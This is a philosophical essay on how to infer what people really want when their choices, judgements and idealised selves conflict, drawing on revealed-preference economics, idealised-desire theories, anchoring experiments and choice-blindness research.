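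DesRoches, adapting an argument by David Gauthier, explains why this is a mistake by Joe's own standards. Suppose Joe faces the same choice at 100 lunches. Each time he is at the counter, he prefers cake today and fruit on every other day. But even then, he prefers 100 pieces of fruit to 100 slices of cake, and if he follows his immediate preference every time, he ends up with the cake. So Joe has a reason to accept the plan to eat fruit even when he is at the counter, and we don't have to side with Joe at the mirror. The exception is a craving so strong that he would be willing to give in to every other craving of equal strength.

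Like Ainslie's bargain, the argument assumes that Joe can't make an exception for today. DesRoches also accepts that the account applies only to people who have such a commitment and recognise their trouble with self-control. It therefore doesn't help with cases such as pricing a mug.

Ostapiuk relies on intentions instead, which has the advantage of filtering out idle talk. Many smokers say they would like to quit, but Ostapiuk counts quitting as what they really want only if they have formed a resolution, in Holton's sense, and tried to keep it. The results sometimes differ from those of DesRoches's test. Tenenbaum's man who resolved to stop eating desserts may, on reflection, see no good reason to stop, in which case he has the intention without the commitment. Holton's cheerful carnivore thinks he should give up meat but has never intended to, so he has no intention for Ostapiuk to protect,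 even though he acts against his own judgement whenever he eats it.

### Leaving the conflict unresolved

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid hidden preferences altogether. They separate the options from what they call *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that someone choosing on the person's behalf would ignore. The position of the cake on the counter is one, and so is the time at which the person chooses. They then define a ranking, P\*:

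*x* P\* *y* when the person never chooses *y* if *x* is available, whatever else is on the menu and whatever the ancillary conditions.

If *x* P\* *y*, then *x* is unambiguously better for the agent. If she sometimes chooses *x* and sometimes *y* when both are available, the criterion ranks neither above the other.

This ranking can't contain a cycle, even if her choices between pairs do. If *x* P\* *y*, *y* P\* *z* and *z* P\* *x*, she could never choose any of the three when offered all of them, but Bernheim and Rangel assume that she chooses something from every menu. They also prove that no other ranking can settle more comparisons without placing an option she was willing to choose from a menu below another option on that menu.

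The criterion often leaves options unranked. Since Joe sometimes takes cake and sometimes fruit, the cafeteria director can conclude only that both are better for him than anything he never takes when they are available. If Ana chooses the gym when she plans her evenings in January and the sofa when the evening arrives, the criterion doesn't rank the gym against the sofa. Choices alone can't settle which of her two choices to trust, so Bernheim and Rangel count both and accept the ambiguity.

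For Ben, the result depends on whether he ever acts on his judgement. If he sometimes arranges things in the morning so that he can't have a third drink, his choices conflict and the criterion doesn't settle whether two drinks or three are better for him. If he never does, he never chooses two drinks when he could have three, so by the criterion the third drink is unambiguously better for him, whatever he thinks about it.

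Bernheim and Rangel let economists exclude some choices from the record before they apply the criterion. Infante and colleagues report that one ground for exclusion is that something impaired the person's ability to carry out the course of action she desired. We could exclude Ben's evening choices on this ground only if we already knew which course of action he desired. Bernheim later suggested a narrower test. According to Thoma, it counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood her options, given the information she had, and would otherwise have chosen a different available option. Ben understands his options, so his third drink isn't a mistake by this test.

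Thoma defends the criterion by treating choices as evidence of more basic desires, such as those for tasty food and good health. People often work out a preference between two options only when they have to choose. If someone chooses the same way in every situation, her basic desires probably favour that option clearly. If her choices vary, her desires may be too vague to rank the options, and then an economist has nothing to correct. This describes Joe well but not Ben, whose judgement and choice are both steady and conflict with each other.

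### The fully informed self

Philosophers wanted to explain how something could be good for a person because of what she wants, even though people often want things that harm them. Peter Railton gave an influential answer in 1986. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation, unlimited imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to get what he wants. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and on Railton's view this is what makes them good for Lonnie.

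Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to be in Lonnie's position, rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. This largely solves Thoma's problem about reading, because someone who knew everything might have no use for books but could still want his ignorant self to have them.

In 1989 David Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He defined valuing something as desiring to desire it, so an unwilling addict doesn't value his drug. Ideal conditions require the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Carl knows what cocaine would do to his life, but to meet them he would also have to imagine in detail what living that life would be like.

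Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) idealises people's reasoning as well as their knowledge. Smith holds that it is desirable for someone to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. She would then have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and she would have examined her desires together and revised them until they formed a coherent and unified set. Smith expects that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. Neither Railton's definition nor Lewis's depends on this agreement.

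### One adviser and many lives

Lonnie-Plus has an easy task because he only has to compare drinks. If Ana asked which of all the lives open to her would be best, her adviser would need to know what each was like to live. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could know this about all of them at once, because what some lives are like depends on not knowing the alternatives. A woman who has never thought of leaving the religious community she grew up in experiences it differently from someone who remembers ten years as a pianist in Paris.

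Suppose the adviser tries out the lives one after another. Her memories of the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. Even if she forgets each life before she starts the next, she has to remember them all at the end to compare them. We cannot be sure that someone who remembers so many lives would respond to any of them as Ana would.

Connie Rosati added in 1995 that appreciating a life takes a certain character as well as information. A shy person and a person who loves attention would experience a stage career very differently. If the adviser could appreciate both experiences, and every other kind of life too, it is unclear what sort of person she would be. Ana might reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so unlike her should have any authority over her.

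A defender of Railton can expect less of the adviser. Few people have to rank all possible lives, and most decisions are more like Lonnie's. If the adviser's ranking of two lives depends on which of them she has lived, the defender can say that neither is better for Ana, as Bernheim and Rangel do when choices conflict. The theory then no longer provides a complete ranking, but it can still explain why milk is bad for Lonnie. This answers Sobel better than it answers Rosati, because even an adviser with a modest task has to be enough like Ana for the adviser's wishes to matter.

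### Why idealise, and how

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who bases value on desire should idealise at all. If we want to know the time, we ask someone with a good watch and good eyesight, because these help her get the right answer, which doesn't depend on her. But on Railton's theory, what is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want, so there is no separate truth for Lonnie-Plus to get right. Enoch finds it ad hoc to idealise just to save the theory from absurd results, such as that milk is good for Lonnie. If we are sure that milk is bad for Lonnie whatever he wants, it may be simpler to stop basing his good on desire.

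Sobel, who is sympathetic to desire-based theories despite his own objection, replied in 2009 that information shows people what they are really choosing. Lonnie wants milk because he expects it to make him feel better. When he learns that it won't, he loses interest for reasons he already had. Bernard Williams's man who wants a gin and tonic doesn't want the petrol in his glass. He only thinks he does, because he mistakes it for gin. Idealising in these cases serves the agent's own concerns and doesn't need an independent standard.

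Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, accepts that idealising makes sense for such mistakes, but thinks they are only a small part of what people want it to correct. Suppose a woman is passionate about a cause because she wants to impress a friend, and would reject the passion if she knew why she had it. She isn't necessarily mistaken about how to get anything she wants. Idealising is supposed to determine which of her concerns should survive, but the answer depends on how it is done.

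Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no false statements or logical errors. An altruist might wonder whether she has to read it to be fully informed. She now thinks it would brainwash her, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. She can't settle this by asking which view is true, because on these theories what is valuable for her depends on which procedure counts as ideal. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake, but can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand.

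Carlsmith concludes that people can't leave the decision to a hypothetical self, because they have to decide which hypothetical selves to trust. In his words, "You have to actively create yourself, often in the here and now."

One reply is that people's actual attitudes already favour some procedures over others. Almost everyone would rather change their mind by learning facts than by a blow to the head. If every procedure that Ana trusts leads to the same answer, she has good reason to accept it. But she might trust a calm, well-rested version of herself in January and, once she is on the sofa, prefer one who remembers what it is like to come home exhausted. Using her attitudes to choose the procedure then brings back the conflict that idealising was supposed to resolve.

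The method is harder to apply to whole populations. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful artificial intelligence should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In his simple starting case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so someone who wants to help him will give him box B. For humanity, the system would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

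This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, except that it compares what hypothetical people would want rather than what actual people choose. Yudkowsky also wanted people's extrapolated wishes to govern how the extrapolation itself works. This partly answers Carlsmith, but somebody still has to choose the initial method of extrapolation, and different initial methods might lead to different results.

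### Idealising the will

More information may do little for Ben, because he already knows what the third drink costs and how he will feel tomorrow. Somebody could tell him more about his liver, but some doctors smoke even though they know the risks. Imagining things more vividly might help, since he would perhaps leave if he could feel the next morning's headache at nine in the evening. But he would also imagine the drink more vividly, and that might keep him at the bar.

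Theorists therefore idealise the will too. Thaler and Sunstein include complete self-control in their better conditions, and Hausman lists akrasia among the flaws that can distort preferences. Smith considers people irrational if they don't want to do what they believe they would want to do if they were fully rational, so his ideal agent isn't akratic. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man trapped by a boulder will die unless he cuts off his hand. He really doesn't want to, but he would want himself to do it if he could think dispassionately.

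Self-control isn't quite like memory or eyesight, though, because before we can give someone more of it, we have to know which of his attitudes should be in control. If we strengthen Ben's judgement against his craving, he goes home. Davidson's man in bed is a harder case. If his judgement is in control, he stays in bed, but someone who identified him with his sense of duty could say that it took self-control to get up and brush his teeth. So idealising Ben's will assumes, rather than reveals, that his judgement matters more than his craving. This is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think observation can't supply. Ben at least shares it, since he regards the third drink as a failure himself.

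A stronger will can also make things worse if the judgement behind it is wrong. If Ana needs sleep in the evenings more than exercise, she would go to the gym exhausted if she had perfect self-control but no new information. Her judgement needs correcting before her will is strengthened, and once she is better informed she might decide that the evenings on the sofa were fine.

Even an idealised self can be a bad one to imitate. Watson described a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Smith used the case in 1995 to distinguish two ways of thinking about an ideal self. If the player treats his ideal self as an *example*, he should do what he would do if he were fully rational and had no such urge, which is walk over and shake the winner's hand. But he is so angry that he will probably hit the winner if he gets close. If he treats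 his ideal self as an *adviser*, he should do what that self would want him to do in his actual state, which is smile and leave quickly. Smith prefers the adviser, and Railton's question to Lonnie-Plus also treats the ideal self as an adviser.

With perfect self-control, Ben could go to the pub with a full wallet, drink lemonade and enjoy the company until closing time. If the actual Ben tried this, he would have a third drink. An adviser would tell him to leave his bank card with his sister and ask her to keep it until the weekend. The ideal Ben would not need this arrangement, because he has no temptation to guard against.

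DesRoches discusses a similar precaution. Joe's cravings come mainly from thirst, so he could drink a litre of water before he enters the cafeteria. DesRoches recommends that he stick to his plan instead, since he would then get the same fruit without the discomfort. That is good advice if Joe will follow it, but an adviser who knew that he would give in at the counter would tell him to drink the water.

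Such advice can also excuse people too easily. In 1986 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, the best person to review a certain book. It would be best if he agreed and wrote the review, which he can do. But if he agrees, he will keep putting it off and never write it, so the editor would do better to ask someone else. An adviser who takes this as given will tell him to decline, even though declining is better only because he would procrastinate.

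For the same reason, an adviser might tell Ana not to join the gym even if, of everything she could do, he most wants her to join and go regularly. His only reason is that he expects her to stay at home and waste her money, so his advice doesn't show that, ideally, she doesn't want to exercise. To predict that she will stay at home, he has to rely on the same record of her evenings that couldn't show what she wanted.

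## Goals the agent has not formulated

An adviser who tells Ana not to join the gym is judging by how she spends ordinary evenings, when no friend is waiting for her there. The forum participant who brought up unformulated goals thought such goals matter to what people would ideally value, even if they would show up only in situations that never arise.

The participant thought that the notion of goal-directed behaviour is precise but that speaking only of it might leave out what is relevant. Psychologists can test whether a rat's lever-pressing has a goal by spoiling the food, but they have no such test for a visit to the gym that Ana has never made. If we count only goals that pass such a test, we get clear answers about her evenings on the sofa but leave out whatever would get her off it, which may be what her doctor most needs to know. To include other goals, we would have to say what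 else qualifies.

The suggestion that people have goals they have not formulated combines three claims: that these goals exist as dispositions to act, that they explain some of what people do, and that they count when we ask what a person should do or what would be good for her. Someone could accept one of these claims without the others.

### When dispositions amount to a goal

Ana's readiness to go if a friend were waiting isn't a goal by itself, and it is evidence of one only if she has other dispositions that lead to the same result. Similarly, she would hand her purse to a man with a knife, but giving money to muggers isn't a goal of hers. Handing it over makes sense because of the many other things she would do to stay alive.

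Those other dispositions also determine which goal it is. Suppose she would go out just as readily if the friend were waiting in a café, and would stay in if the friend sent a message saying not to bother. Then she seems to want company, or to avoid letting people down, and fitness has little to do with it. If she would go out for the gym but not for the café, she may want to get fit and need a push. Her actual evenings would look the same in either case. (Even a full list of her dispositions would fit any goal whatever if we assumed nothing about how she makes mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.)

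Goals that show up only in hypothetical situations need more care, because some situations would reveal a disposition that a person already has and others would give her a new one. Ordinary steel becomes brittle in extreme cold, but it isn't brittle at room temperature. Similarly, if Ana spent ten years in a convent, she might come to value silence above everything else, but that doesn't make silence one of her goals now. The situations that philosophers imagine to draw out someone's ideal values vary greatly in how much they would change her. Telling Ana that the gym's pool is heated would hardly change her, whereas the novel Carlsmith imagines would turn an altruist into an egoist. The more a situation would change her, the less it can show about what she already wants.

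### What a procrastinator gets out of it

An unformulated goal can explain what Ana has done only if it affected her actual behaviour, not if it would operate only in hypothetical situations. A commenter in another forum discussion, about whether procrastinators secretly prefer to procrastinate, described how such a goal could affect behaviour. The commenter argued that people can truthfully say they don't want to do something while wanting part of what doing it brings about. They mostly notice a habit when it causes trouble, so they think about the trouble and overlook what the habit does for them. The commenter compared them to clients who give a programmer a list of features when the programmer needs to know what the software is for.

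Leo, a student, puts off his dissertation every day and sincerely hates doing so. But while it is unfinished, nobody can tell him that it is bad. If he is putting it off to avoid that verdict, he will probably do equally dull work promptly when nobody will judge it, and start writing if his supervisor offers to read rough drafts without grading them. Somebody who only disliked the effort would put off both kinds of work.

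The hypothesis about Leo is worth taking seriously because it makes these predictions. Without them, hidden goals are too easy to invent, since every habit leads to something and one can always say the person wanted it. Ben may have a hidden goal too. If he would stay just as late drinking lemonade, he probably orders the third drink for the company, but company doesn't explain the order if he would leave as soon as the barman stopped serving alcohol.

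### Emily and Huckleberry Finn

The best support for the claim that unformulated goals carry normative weight comes from people who seem right to act against their own judgement. Nomy Arpaly (2000) gives the example of Emily, who has always thought it best to take a doctorate in chemistry. As the years pass, she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated. She reconsiders from time to time, but gives these feelings little weight and concludes she should carry on. In fact she has very good reasons to leave, because her talents don't suit a career in chemistry and the people who do well in the programme are very different from her. Suppose she quits on impulse one day because of how she feels, while still thinking she ought to stay.

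Arpaly thinks Emily acts rationally in leaving, though Emily doesn't know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that leaving conflicts with her judgment that she should stay but fits many more of her beliefs and desires. "An agent's best judgment is just another belief," Arpaly writes, and it can be as badly founded as any other.

Alison McIntyre made a similar argument in 1990, using a case that Jonathan Bennett took from Mark Twain's novel. Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he doesn't do it. He bases his judgement that he should mainly on the property rights of Miss Watson, who claims to own Jim. Huck would call it his judgement of what is best overall, but he reached it without considering most of what was relevant, including his affection for Jim.

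Huck is a good example of someone with an unformulated goal. He would never list protecting Jim among his aims, because he thinks it is wrong, but he protects him when it matters. Emily's case is less clear because the story doesn't specify what she wants instead of chemistry, and some of her reasons for leaving are facts about her talents, which could be reasons whatever her goals were. We could say that her restlessness expresses an unstated wish for work that suits her, or just that she is unhappy and her unhappiness is a sign that something is wrong.

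Emily's reason for leaving also matters. If she had quit because of a horoscope, she would have done what she had good reason to do, but only by luck. Philosophers distinguish acting in line with one's reasons from responding to them, and Arpaly's argument works only if Emily is responding to hers. This is plausible if she gets restless in the laboratory and recovers whenever she does something else. If her low mood came from an undiagnosed illness unrelated to chemistry, leaving would be a lucky accident.

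### Whether Emily still makes a mistake

Many philosophers would reply that Emily's reasoning is faulty however well things turn out, because she reached a conclusion about what her reasons support and then ignored it. They can agree that the conclusion was wrong and still say that she should have corrected it before she acted.

Arpaly can accept part of this. In a passage from her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she writes that following her best judgement can make someone "significantly irrational" when acting against it would make her "only trivially so". On this view Emily commits a fault by leaving, but would commit a worse one by staying. The remaining disagreement is largely about which failing should be called "irrational". Some philosophers use the word mainly for attitudes that don't fit together, and others for failing to respond to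 the reasons one has.

Arpaly doesn't advise people to act against their best judgement, as another blog post, *acting rationally* (2019), points out. Nobody could follow such advice, because if Emily became convinced that she should ignore her verdict and leave, leaving would be her new verdict. She could recognise only afterwards that the impulse had been wiser. In the post's example, someone goes to a film when he thinks he should be working on a paper, and might realise the next day that going was more rational. So Ben can't appeal to Arpaly at the bar. His sister might still wonder whether he stays because of something his verdict leaves out, such as having nobody to talk to at home.

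These cases show that a verdict can leave out things that matter to a person, but not that every goal it leaves out deserves satisfaction. A man might want his brother to fail without admitting it, and the wish might affect many small decisions, such as which of his brother's calls he returns. An ideal adviser who knew this would probably want him to lose the wish. The participant's claim is therefore most plausible if it means that an adviser has to take unformulated goals into account, whether or not a given goal counts in favour of acting on it.

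### Bids that followed a social security number

To learn about a goal that someone has never stated, an observer will usually ask her questions, and she may make up the answers on the spot. Psychologists use the term *constructed preferences* for preferences that people form when a situation calls for them. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports an example in which 55 business students saw six products, including wines, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price, said whether she would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most she would pay for it. A random draw decided whether one of her answers would lead to a sale, so she had a reason to answer honestly.

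The digits had nothing to do with the products, but students with higher numbers offered more for all six. Students with numbers in the highest fifth would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth would pay $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one. If her number is 25, that price falls within her range for the ordinary wine, so the range doesn't determine whether she buys it. If she says yes, for whatever reason, she then treats that answer as a precedent and has to value the better wine at more than $25. Her choices will look orderly and may satisfy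 all the axioms of revealed preference, but only because she remembers her first answer. An economist could fit a utility function to them and still be wrong to think that she had those values before she answered.

The students may not have known how much they would enjoy the products. To rule this out, the researchers played an unpleasant 30-second noise to 132 people, so that the participants knew exactly what they were pricing. They then asked one group whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, asked a second group the same question with 50 cents, and gave a third group no price. Over nine rounds with real payments, the 50-cent group asked for an average of about 60 cents to listen again, the 10-cent group asked for 40, and the third group asked for 44.

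Later attempts to repeat the work had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used random numbers from a computer and found almost no effect. Among 79 students who named selling prices, the correlation between number and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 across six products, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. In a second experiment, with buying prices, the correlations were all close to zero, and the numbers had no effect on how people priced simple lotteries. Other researchers also failed to repeat the experiment with the noise. The research blog Data Colada defended the original, arguing that the effect in that replication was smaller in cents but comparable in relative terms, and that a statistical test made selective reporting an unlikely explanation of the first results.

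Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to find out why earlier results conflicted. In three new experiments, each extra dollar in the arbitrary number raised people's bids by about 19 to 26 cents. The source of the number, a social security card or a shuffled deck, made no detectable difference, and neither did the setting, a class or a laboratory. The effect also persisted when people were asked to recall what they had paid for similar things. Yoon and colleagues then pooled these results with earlier ones and found an average correlation of 0.27, meaning that the number accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in bids.

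*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 measured effects, finds that irrelevant numbers generally have a large influence on judgements, but that the influence is smaller or absent when the number is random or when people have incentives. Both conditions applied to the students' bids, so the effect on them is probably real but much weaker than the keyboard figures suggest.

For unformulated goals, the students' steady ranking of the products matters as much as the prices that shifted. Before the class began, they apparently had no exact price in mind for a keyboard, but nearly all of them would have taken it over the trackball. If unformulated goals are similar, asking someone about a goal may reveal that she cares about it while partly creating her answer about how much.

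### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

Choice blindness casts more doubt on people's explanations of their choices than on the prices they put on things. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when later reports were included.

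The reasons participants gave for the swapped photographs were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so these can't have been the reasons for the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding, so they had kept some of their original preference.

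Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found much the same when they swapped the jams and teas that people had just chosen by taste or smell. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. But detection varies between studies. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected about 40 per cent of the changes to their answers (107 of 264). *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that about 10 per cent of adolescents objected at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed. How relevant the choice was to them made little difference.

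Perhaps many people notice the swaps but don't like to say so. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) measured people's pupils, which widened more on swapped trials whether or not the person said anything. It concludes that people detect the swaps but hesitate to report them. Wider pupils don't prove that people consciously noticed, since they may show only that some part of the brain registered a difference. Still, the study makes it harder to argue that people have no idea what they chose.

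This is evidence that people know what they chose, but it doesn't make their explanations more reliable. A participant who knows she is holding the wrong photograph but politely explains why she picked it is giving a reason she doesn't have. If Leo's supervisor asks him what he is really avoiding, Leo might give a fluent answer because he believes it, or because the supervisor seems to expect one.

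### Telling a standing goal from a made-up answer

Suppose Ana's sister asks her whether she joined the gym because she misses her school swimming team. Ana has never thought of this, but she immediately says it must be the reason. She may have recognised a goal she had had for years, or her sister may have just given her one.

One way to find out is to check whether Ana gives the same answer when asked in different ways. Her sister could ask her on another day what she would like to do with a free Saturday, or offer her a choice between swimming alone and training with a club. If Ana talks about the team only after somebody else mentions it, the question probably produced the answer.

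Some instability is compatible with a real goal, though. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Hunger evidently affected their choices, but this doesn't show that the people who picked apples cared about their health only after lunch. The best candidate for a standing goal is a preference that stays the same when the question changes, such as the students' ranking of the keyboard over the trackball.

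A better test is whether the supposed goal affected anything Ana did before anyone asked about it. If she paid extra in January for a gym with a pool, and has kept her old team jacket through three house moves, her sister's question can't have caused either. Huck passes this test because he protects Jim without anyone suggesting that he wants to. Emily's growing restlessness is also unprompted, though it shows that she wants to leave chemistry more clearly than it shows what she wants instead.

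Ana's sister could also tell her about the influence and see whether she still has the goal. "I only said that because I'd been looking at old photographs," she might say. If Ana shrugs and forgets about the team, it probably didn't matter much to her. If she says that it's true anyway, that is some evidence that it did. But she has to consider that the suggestion may have changed her answer. Knowing where it came from isn't enough, since the students knew that their digits were arbitrary and were influenced anyway. A student who learned that her number had raised her bid would have little reason to defend $56 for a keyboard, but she could still prefer the keyboard to the trackball.

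### Where the tests run out

Ana's sister can ask her for the first time only once. If she asks again, Ana may repeat her answer because she remembers giving it, as the bidders apparently did, so her consistency will prove little. Researchers avoided this problem by giving different numbers to different people and comparing the groups. The comparison showed that the numbers affected bids on average, but not that any particular student would have bid less with a different number. Ana's sister has only one person to ask, so she can't find out how Ana would have answered a neutral question at the same moment.

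Unprompted behaviour can reveal a goal only if the goal has had a chance to affect what the agent does. If Ana has never lived near a swimming club, the lack of any sign that she wanted to join one is weak evidence that she didn't. This is a problem for the goals that the forum participant had in mind, which might operate only in hypothetical situations. Ana's sister could create the situation by getting a friend to wait for Ana beside the pool. If Ana goes, she may be going to swim, to see the friend or to be polite, so her sister could have the friend wait in a café on another evening for comparison. But a few pleasant evenings at the pool could give Ana a wish that she didn't have before.

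Telling Ana about the influence is an imperfect test for a different reason, because where a goal came from doesn't settle whether she has it. Most people owe some of their strongest attachments to their parents or to chance. Learning about an influence can also destroy a real goal. If a therapist convinced Ana that she had swum only to please her mother, she might lose interest in the team, even though the wish to swim had shaped her choices for years. Her reaction shows what she endorses now, which matters to anyone advising her, but it is weaker evidence of what she wanted before.

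People can also come to have a goal because they stated it in answer to a question. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that, after a swap in such experiments, people sometimes like the option they first rejected more than they did before. If Ana joins a swimming club because of what she told her sister and trains every Thursday for a year, she will have the goal by then and will pass every test for it. To find out whether she already had it when her sister asked, an observer would need evidence from before the conversation. Even that might not be enough, because Ana may have had only a vague liking for water and company, just as the students had a range of prices they would accept rather than an exact figure.
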